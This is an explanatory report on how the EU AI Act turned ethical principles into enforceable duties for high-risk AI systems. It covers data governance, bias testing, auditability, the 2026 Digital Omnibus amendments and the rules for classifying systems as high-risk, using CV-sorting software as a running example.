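# From Ethical Guidance to Enforceable Duties for High-Risk AI: Data Governance, Testing, Incident Reporting and Audit

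## How ethical principles for AI became law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs AI systems and models sold or used in the EU. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which are roughly those that perform a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or serve a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring. Before the Act, most rules written specifically for AI were soft guidance, meaning principles, codes and checklists that no authority can compel anyone to follow. The Act turned part of that guidance into binding duties, whose breach can lead to an order, a fine or a claim in court. Some principles never reached the binding text, and the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

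### The wave of principles

Governments, companies, professional bodies and research institutes began publishing ethical principles for AI in large numbers around 2016. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 such documents and identified eleven recurring values. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No value appeared in all 84. The documents also agree less than these counts suggest, because the categories were broad. "Justice and fairness" included consistency, inclusion, equity, non-discrimination, plurality and reversibility, so two documents could be counted as agreeing while recommending quite different things.

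Few of the ethical guidelines for AI could be enforced. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch kept a public inventory of them, and Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, reported that only a fraction of the more than 160 entries had enforcement mechanisms. CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI* puts the number at ten. That is low even for voluntary documents, since a company or professional body can write sanctions into its own code. Thilo Hagendorff, then at the University of Tübingen, reviewed 22 of the major guidelines, asked whether they actually affected decisions in AI development, and answered, "No, most often not."

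### Seven requirements and what became of them

One set of guidelines had more of a future than the rest. The European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes its laws, had appointed an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, on its definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. To be trustworthy a system should meet seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises. (A checklist for self-assessment followed in July 2020.)

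The table matches each requirement with the articles of the Act that incorporate it. The Act does not list these matches, so they are based on the wording of the articles in the amended version that the law firm Osborne Clarke compiled in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

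| Requirement of 2019 | Article of the Act | What the article demands of high-risk systems, unless noted |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system while it is in use |
| Technical robustness and safety | 15, with 9 on risk management | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data for training, validation and testing |
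| Transparency | 12 and 13; 50 | Automatic logs, and instructions that let deployers interpret the output; under Article 50, disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, whether high-risk or not |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10(2)(f) and (g); 16(l) | Checks of the data for bias, measures against it, and accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Nothing binding among the high-risk requirements |
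| Accountability | 11, 17 and 18 | Technical documentation, and a quality management system that assigns responsibilities |

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. That is a fair description of where the Act's themes come from. Under Recital 7, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. But Recital 27 describes the seven principles as "non-binding", and the Act did not change that. The binding rules are in the articles, which are narrower than the principles.

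The expert group wanted data, systems and even business models to be transparent, with explanations adapted to whoever had a stake in the decision. Article 13 is much narrower, focusing on the deployer and leaving out business models. An employer who buys CV-sorting software, for example, must get instructions clear enough to interpret its rankings, but an applicant whom the software ranks last has no claim under that article. Article 10 covers the data governance half of the group's requirement on privacy and data governance. Privacy remains under the EU's existing data protection law, which the Act leaves in place apart from a few exceptions, one of which lets developers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. Article 10 also keeps the fairness requirement's examination of data sets for bias but omits its request that developers involve stakeholders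 throughout a system's life.

Other principles became more precise as they became law. Almost any arrangement could satisfy the phrase "proper oversight mechanisms", but Article 14 lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, including disregarding its output and halting it with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, which an inspector could check. This requirement does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

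The main omission from the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 is societal and environmental well-being. The expert group asked that AI be sustainable and benefit future generations, and that developers consider its impact on society. Article 1 includes environmental protection among the Act's aims, and serious harm to the environment counts as a "serious incident", but Recital 165 only encourages providers and deployers to address environmental sustainability "on a voluntary basis". A high-risk system that uses far more energy than it needs therefore does not breach any of those eight articles. The group also listed redress under accountability, but the articles among the eight that cover accountability contain duties to document and manage, and give an injured person no remedy.

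### From White Paper to amendment

In February 2020 a Commission White Paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk applications of AI, and in 2021 the Commission presented a draft regulation that sorted AI by risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (last updated by its research service in October 2026), the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, made several changes. The main addition was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages.

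On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, which became the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Technical standards and the national authorities were late, so the legislators judged that the high-risk rules could not sensibly start on 2 August 2026 as planned, and postponed them.

Sources give different dates for the passage of the Omnibus. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, probably a slip for 29 June. The European Parliament's adopted text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 June, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records adoption on 29 June, which completed the process. The law is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley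 notes.

Besides the postponement, the Omnibus added a prohibition, widened the Commission's supervisory role, and stopped the high-risk requirements from applying directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### A product-safety law

The ideas in the Act come from ethics, but most of its procedures come from the method the EU has developed since the 1980s to regulate toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements for a product, such as that a toy must not poison a child. Standards bodies turn these requirements into technical specifications. The manufacturer then checks its product against the requirements, in some cases with an outside body, in a procedure called conformity assessment. If the product passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration, puts the CE marking on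 the product and may sell it in every member state. Public authorities inspect products already on the market and can order a manufacturer to repair, withdraw or recall them.

High-risk AI follows the same path. Under Article 16, a provider must put its system through conformity assessment, draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, and correct the system if it later turns out not to comply. It must also demonstrate conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request. Under Article 18, it must keep the technical documentation for ten years. None of the 2019 principles came with such requirements. The main attraction of this approach for turning guidance into duties is that a named party is responsible for the system and must keep a file that an authority is entitled to read.

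The product-safety model fits AI imperfectly. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy, but whether a data set is "sufficiently representative" or a level of accuracy "appropriate" depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states. Toy law also protects the family that buys the toy, whereas the customer for CV-sorting software is the employer and the person at risk is the applicant, who never sees the instructions. This may be part of why Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, such as the employer, but not for applicants. The model probably also explains some of what the Act left out. Article 9 limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the slow effects of AI on democracy or the climate are hard to attribute to one product.

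### Risk tiers and parties

How much the Act demands depends on the tier into which a system falls. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits nine practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth, which the Omnibus added, is AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
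- **High risk.** This tier holds AI safety components of regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and the listed sensitive uses (Annex III), such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. These systems carry the requirements in the table above.
- **Limited risk.** Here the duties are about disclosure, as when a company must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems belong here, and the Act leaves them almost alone. Their providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

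The Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities rather than through its risk tiers, because a model has no single use by which to rank it. It sets extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

A firm that writes CV-sorting software and sells it under its own name is a provider, even if it is based outside the EU. A bank that uses the software to hire is a deployer. A person using AI for private, non-professional purposes is neither. The provider carries out the conformity assessment for this kind of software itself. Some other systems, including certain biometric ones, may need to be assessed with the involvement of a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity. Once the software is on sale, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, oversees it and can order its correction or withdrawal.

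The AI Office is a European body, while the other authorities are national. It is a department of the Commission, and the Act's references to it legally mean the Commission. It supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also has exclusive competence over AI systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group made both, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep certain fields, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to the Council's statement on the final vote in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Two competing CV-sorting systems could therefore have different supervisors, depending on who trained the underlying models.

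### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus changed the dates for the part of the Act that matters most for high-risk systems and left most of the Act on its original schedule. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to a recital, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and redesign as little as possible afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

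The dates below come from the amended Act and from the timeline of Parliament's research service.

| Date | What starts to apply | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy duty (softened in 2026) | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies and governance; most penalty rules | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes; marking of AI-generated content by new systems; the AI Office's enforcement powers | Applies |
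| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking of content by systems on the market before August 2026 | Applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out new AI | Later |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | Later |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Later |
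| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Later |

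## What makes a duty enforceable and auditable

A duty's value to someone outside the company that owes it depends on whether the duty is enforceable and auditable. It is enforceable if the rule names who owes it, when it arises, what that party must do, who may check, and what follows from a breach. It is auditable if there is also a standard for judging the party's conduct and a record to judge it from, so that someone else can decide from evidence whether the party met the duty.

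*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's decisions understandable to people. If a bank kept its credit model's data, logs and test results, an auditor can check whether the model stayed within a required error limit, even if nobody can explain why it turned down a particular applicant. Transparency and explainability make the auditor's work easier, but even a large amount of published information may not help much if nobody has specified what it should show.

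The table below applies the seven elements to a legal duty, the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act, and to a voluntary standard, ISO/IEC 42001. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work.

| Element | AI literacy (Article 4) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
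|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Any organisation that chooses to adopt it |
| When | Since 2 February 2025 | While the organisation wants a certificate |
| What | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI on its behalf | A working management system for AI |
| Who may check | National market surveillance authorities | A certification body that the organisation hires |
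| What follows from breach | Penalties under national law | No certificate |
| Standard | None | The numbered clauses of the document |
| Record | Internal notes, in any form | The documents that the clauses call for |

An auditor can check whether a company meets each clause of ISO/IEC 42001, but no authority can make a company adopt the standard. A customer can, however, require it in a contract, which a court can then enforce. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it is weak evidence that any one product is unbiased.

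The literacy duty has the opposite problem. It originally required companies to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, but the Act did not define "sufficient". Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) explains that the Commission declined to add strict or specific requirements because the right level depends on the context. The Commission then proposed to drop the duty on companies and make the Commission and member states promote literacy instead. Its list of frequently asked questions described this as an alternative to "enforcing unspecified obligations on operators". The European Parliament and Council kept the duty in the Omnibus but weakened it. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

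Companies need few records to comply with the AI literacy duty. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that internal training records are enough and that no certificate is needed. In *EU AI Act Article 4*, Clemens (2026) advises freelancers that a one-page note on the AI tools they use and a short dated list of what they have read or watched are enough. Clemens runs a job platform and is not an authority on the Act, but the advice fits its wording. The amendment made the duty easier to audit in one narrow sense, because an inspector can see from such a list that someone took measures. The list does not show whether anyone learned anything, and the law no longer requires that they did.

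### From a principle to a record

The example of a company that sells CV-sorting software shows how a principle such as "avoid unfair bias" acquires a standard and a record. Many organisations have some version of this principle in their ethical charters, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposed an internal audit method for AI developers. The principle covers the data, the ranking, and arguably whether software should rank job applicants at all. But it does not specify who must do what, and two honest people could disagree about whether the company has kept to it.

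The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, the checklist that the Commission's expert group issued in July 2020, turned the principle into questions for developers. One is whether the developer has a strategy or procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, both in the input data and in the design of the algorithm. Someone at the company now has to answer, and knows where to look. The question is for companies that already plan to build the system, so it leaves out whether software should be ranking people. A company can also answer "yes" however poor its strategy is, because the list is for self-assessment and no outsider has a right to see the reply.

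The legal requirement is in Article 10(2), points (f) and (g), which the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives in its amended form. From December 2027, the provider of CV-sorting software must examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those it identifies. The law adds a responsible party, a date, an authority that may check, and consequences. It also drops the word "unfair" and limits the examination to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Software that marks people down for sending their CV in an unusual file format treats them unfairly, but that would be hard to fit into any of these categories. Point (g) applies to the biases that the provider found under point (f), so a provider that looks less carefully has less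 to fix. An authority could object that the examination was too shallow, but it would need some standard for how thorough an examination should be.

The Act does not prescribe the internal control, meaning the procedure a company uses to ensure that the examination happens. The company might name an employee who did not build the model to compare its results for different groups before each release, with the power to stop the release. This check would miss groups on which the company has no data. The company may know applicants' sex and age but not their ethnicity or disabilities, and the exception for using such sensitive data to correct bias, now in Article 4a, applies only if other data is not enough. Many companies will probably test only the groups they already have data on.

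The next step is to define a measure. Suppose the software shortlists 60 of the 200 men in a test set and 45 of the 200 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. If the company requires a ratio of at least 0.8, a figure familiar from US guidance on hiring, it must stop the release. Two people with the same test results will get the same answer, which was not true at any earlier step. But the ratio captures only one idea of fairness. It does not show, for instance, whether the rejected women were better qualified than the shortlisted men.

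The company also chose the pass mark itself. Agarwal and Nene divide AI governance into five layers (laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification) and use fairness as one of their two test cases. They observe that laws like the Act may require fairness assessments but often do not specify the methods or benchmarks. European standards could supply them, but their delay was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed, and without them the company designs its own test and judges the result.

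The last step is the record, which is mostly the technical documentation. Under Article 11(1), as the European Parliament and Council amended it, this file must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance. A useful entry for the bias test would contain the date, the versions of the model and the test set, the groups, both shortlisting rates, the pass mark, the reviewer's name and the decision. An inspector can then recalculate the 0.75 two years later and ask why the company released the software despite that result. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, so their entries could be thinner, and any company's file can include results only for the tests it ran.

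A broad moral principle has now narrowed to one ratio for two groups in one test set. Much of the principle has been lost, mostly through the legal wording and the choice of measure. But anyone with the file can show that the software failed the company's own test, whereas nobody could have shown a breach of the original principle.

### Mittelstadt's argument and the replies

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) used a comparison with medicine to argue that principles are not enough on their own. Many AI guidelines had converged on principles close to the classic four of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Such principles do influence what medical practitioners do, but Mittelstadt attributed this to four supports that AI development lacks, and concluded that agreement on principles was no reason to expect the same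 success in AI.

One support is the aim, broadly shared by doctors, of improving the patient's health. Doctors also owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe theirs to shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Private hospitals and drug companies also have to make money, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. If AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to the people affected, he argues, the principled approach could count as a success. The Act meets that test only in part, because the provider of CV-sorting software must check its data for bias whether or not it cares about applicants, but has no duty to put their interests first.

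Medicine also has centuries of professional history, which have produced a detailed account of what a good doctor does. But much of its progress in ethics came from scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the US research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers might learn from their own failures in the same way, though Mittelstadt gives a reason to expect them to learn more slowly. A doctor often sees the harm that a bad decision causes, while developers may never find out what their system did to people, and it is rarely possible to trace a fault to one member of a large team.

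The third premise is that medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing and precedents from earlier cases. In 2019 the comparable methods for AI were mostly academic. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* offers a partial reply by proposing that internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before launch. This procedure does not settle what "fair" means. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", one with several conflicting meanings that people can hold rationally and sincerely. More research on methods is unlikely to end this disagreement. Legislation can get around it, because the legislature had the authority to choose which kinds of bias Article 10 covers, whether or not everyone agrees with its choice.

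Finally, medicine has malpractice law and boards that can take away a doctor's licence, while computing associations can only expel a member, who can go on working. Mittelstadt thought stronger accountability for AI unlikely in the near term, but the Act entered into force in Europe five years later. As the paper proposed, the Act places its duties on organisations, but it does not require developers of high-risk AI to be licensed, which the paper also suggested.

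The word "alone" makes the conclusion modest, and few defenders of principles would deny it. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) makes a much stronger claim, that the principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. The history of the Act counts against calling them meaningless. The 2019 guidelines had no sanctions behind them, but five years later most of their themes were in binding articles.

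### Evidence on codes and soft law

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest professional bodies in computing, changes decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then faced 11 dilemmas, for example about collecting user data or reporting a problem, and for each chose one of two actions or "unsure".

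The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students in the code group who had barely looked at the material did not change this result.

The experiment leaves open whether codes of ethics affect decisions. The control group was also told that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal, and it measured only what people said they would do after a single reading. In the user-data dilemma, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second of the two actions, against 46% of those who did not, and the students differed in the same direction (52% against 35%). These gaps could easily be chance, particularly with 11 dilemmas to compare, but with such small groups the study could also miss a real effect of that size.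 Earlier studies of codes in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical decisions where a code was present.

One side result suggests that consequences may influence students' choices. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so the better-informed students may simply have been more careful people.

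Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes had an effect only when organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them.

Before the Act, few organisations had built enforcement into their AI guidelines. According to CEPIS, ten of the more than 160 guidelines in AlgorithmWatch's inventory had enforcement mechanisms. If the meta-analysis's findings hold for the others, most of them probably changed little.

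### What soft guidance does better

Non-binding guidance is quicker to produce than law. The Commission's expert group turned its draft guidelines into a final version in under four months, finishing in April 2019. The corresponding legal duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 at the earliest, more than eight years later. For most of that time, a company that wanted to act responsibly had the guidelines and little else written specifically for AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* similarly argues that, without universal standards, declared principles at least give internal auditors something to check against.

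Non-binding guidance also spreads across borders more easily than law. In May 2019, 42 countries, including the United States, adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They could agree partly because the principles were not binding. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies only if they have some connection to the EU, such as selling a system there.

The record is mixed on whether soft guidance is easier to revise, as its defenders often argue. McNamara and colleagues mention that the Association for Computing Machinery updated its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The EU's Omnibus, by contrast, took effect eight months after it was proposed. An association can change its code whenever it likes, but it may have little reason to without deadlines or complaints from regulated companies.

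The same features have a drawback. A pledge that binds nobody is easy to sign, and Mittelstadt warns that companies' public commitments can give policymakers a reason not to legislate. The EU legislated anyway, and the guidelines served as a kind of first draft for the law. Soft guidance seems most useful as a draft for legislation, or where nobody yet knows how to write a workable duty.

### A law made mostly of process

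The principles did not become a list of technical limits when they became law. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens examined how much of the Act's high-risk chapter deals with risks specific to AI. They split Articles 8 to 15 into single requirements, using words such as "shall" to separate them. Of the 111 candidates, they removed 24 that placed no obligation of their own on companies, including all of Article 8, leaving 87.

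Four raters then sorted these requirements into three categories. They judged that 27 (31%) address a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased data or people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Another 40 (46%) require a process, and 20 (23%) require a document. Most of the AI-specific requirements are in three articles: 11 of the 19 in Article 10 on data, 8 of the 12 in Article 14 on human oversight, and 6 of the 8 in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of the 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, is AI-specific. The team also used the raters' notes to compile a list of 40 distinct sources of risk that the articles cover. The AI-specific requirements did not explicitly address several topics, including explainability, emergent behaviour and "distribution shift" (when the data in use differ from the training data).

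The exact percentages deserve some caution. The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But agreement was lowest, at 0.61, on which requirements were AI-specific. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues say that people with legal training should repeat the exercise. The Omnibus has since moved Article 10(5), from which three of the 40 risk sources come, to the new Article 4a. Counting requirements also ignores their importance. The duty to put the provider's contact details in the instructions counts as much as the duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

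Two thirds of the requirements concern process and paperwork, which isn't necessarily a fault. According to the study, EU product law usually works this way because the state of the art changes too fast for legislators to set the technical details themselves. Article 9 also covers more than the count suggests. It requires providers to identify known and foreseeable risks, including ones that no article names, whereas a fixed list of AI risks from 2024 would already look dated.

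Process and documentation duties are also the easiest to audit. An inspector can check in minutes whether a risk management file exists and who last updated it, but may need months and an expert to decide whether a system is robust enough. That ease creates a risk, because companies may well put their effort into whatever produces a good file. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Mittelstadt notes that people often follow codes of ethics in letter rather than spirit, or as a checklist, and a legal duty to keep documents encourages the same response.

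So the proportion does not seem to be a fault in itself. The problem arises when process duties have no technical standard behind them, because the provider then identifies its own risks, chooses its own tests and records both. The company with the CV-sorting software could have an up-to-date risk management system and complete documentation, but still set its pass mark at 0.7 instead of 0.8 and release the version that scored 0.75. Whether an authority could call that a breach of Article 10 depends largely on what the European standards require for bias testing.

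## Which systems count as high-risk, and who decides

The company with the CV-sorting software has to meet Article 10 and the Act's other high-risk duties only if its software is high-risk. The company decides this itself before the software goes on sale, and no authority has to agree. If it concludes that the software is not high-risk, it can skip the bias checks, the conformity assessment and the incident reports, though a market surveillance authority may overrule it later.

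Article 6 contains the test and requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples. These were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to the software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The examples below come from the May draft, so some may change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but inspectors will probably start from them.

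### AI in regulated products

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under Article 6(1), the system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. The product must also require a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The Omnibus narrowed this route. The European Parliament and Council now define a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, performance or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that detects a hand caught in a lift door is therefore a safety component, but software that chooses which lift to send to shorten waiting times is not, provided that a fault in it can't hurt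 anyone. The failure test is harder for a provider to avoid than the purpose test, because it depends on what happens when the component breaks rather than on how the provider describes it.

Products that need outside assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference, no longer qualify, and machinery has moved to its own law. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already protect people well enough for particular duties under the Act to be limited. (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028, but the published regulation has 2027.)

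### Listed uses and the exemption

The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under this route, a system can be high-risk only if its use is on the closed list for its area, which the Commission can amend. The employment list, for example, includes AI for recruiting or selecting people. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. Having a human make the final decision does not take a system off the list.

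Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems on the ground that they pose no significant risk of harm. In practice, the provider has to show that the system fits one of four descriptions rather than measure the risk. The European Commission wants authorities to read these descriptions narrowly. The table gives examples from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | A system that could be exempt | What would rule the exemption out |
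|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks applicants' bar membership numbers against the official register | Scoring or ranking the applicants |
| Improving finished human work | Flags errors or contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looks for bias in anonymised records of earlier hiring | Replacing or influencing an assessment without proper human review |
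| Preparatory task | Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Recommending what to do in an individual case |

These exemptions do not apply to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve judgement or prediction. The rule can also cover systems that profile someone other than the applicant. The Commission's example is a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

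The profiling rule removes the exemption for Annex III systems that profile people, but it does not add any uses to Annex III. A system that profiles a shop's customers to recommend shoes is not high-risk, because recommending shoes is not on the list.

### Claiming the exemption, and losing it

Before selling an exempted system, the provider must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment should state the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it and why, and why it does not profile anyone. An authority can ask for this document at any time.

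The Commission had proposed to abolish the registration. Parliament and the Council kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two of the nine items in the entry: the list of countries where the system is on sale and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on, so a researcher could learn that it claims "narrow procedural task" but not how it justifies the claim. Deleting the summary saves the provider very little work, since it has to write out its reasons for the file anyway.

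Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk can evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it requires the provider to make the system comply with the Act, and it informs the Commission and other member states if the system is also used outside the authority's country. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* summary, the authority takes provisional measures if the provider does not comply. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can also face a fine.

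Documentation and registration apply to providers that accept that their system falls under Annex III and then claim the exemption. A provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III would register nothing, so an authority would have to find the system some other way.

### Three cases from recruitment

**Software that ranks CVs** is high-risk. The Commission's draft describes a nearly identical tool, which compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5". Recruiters in the example can override the ranking, but it remains a primary input to their decision. The exemption does not apply because ranking is more than a procedural or preparatory task. Predicting how well someone would do a job is also almost certainly profiling, which would rule out the exemption on its own.

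A tool that only reformats CVs is probably exempt. The draft treats converting file formats, or sorting degrees into standard categories, as preparatory work as long as the tool doesn't judge the value of what it sorts. The tool can lose the exemption if the vendor adds a label marking some CVs as "less useful", because it is then evaluating applicants. An unchanged tool can also lose the exemption if the vendor builds it into a ranking product. The Commission treats the combination as one system, which stops providers from splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts.

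**A general chatbot** is a harder case. Suppose a manager pastes in five CVs and asks which candidate is strongest. Evaluating candidates is a listed high-risk use, and because it involves profiling here, no exemption applies. But the chatbot's maker did not build it specifically for hiring, and it isn't obvious who should be held responsible.

When an employer uses a chatbot for recruitment, whether the maker owes the provider's duties depends first on how the maker presents the chatbot. If the instructions, terms and advertising offer it for almost any purpose and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of its intended purpose. The chatbot is then high-risk, the maker is its provider, and the employer is a deployer. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not exempt a maker whose advertisements show the chatbot shortlisting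 applicants.

If the maker has excluded recruitment clearly and everywhere, the chatbot is not high-risk when it goes on sale, and the employer may become the provider. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
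- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that adopts the chatbot as its screening tool seems to have changed the chatbot's purpose. It would then need technical documentation for a system it did not build. Article 25(2) normally obliges the original provider to help with documentation, share known failure modes and give access for testing. But this obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker did so in this example, so the employer must meet the duties without a right to the maker's help.

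It is less clear whether one manager's use of the chatbot on one afternoon changes its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider has written about the system, and it treats foreseeable misuse as a separate concept. A court could decide that the manager misused the chatbot without changing its purpose, and then nobody would owe the five candidates the high-risk duties. That argument would be weaker for an employer whose HR department wrote a standard prompt and told every manager to use it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and this situation seems too common to leave out.

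### How clear the test is in practice

In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the appliedAI Institute in Munich assessed 106 AI systems used in companies. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. These figures are out of date because they rest on drafts of the Act. The final exemption, the narrower definition of a safety component and the Commission's examples have probably resolved some of the doubtful cases, but the chatbot shows that others remain.

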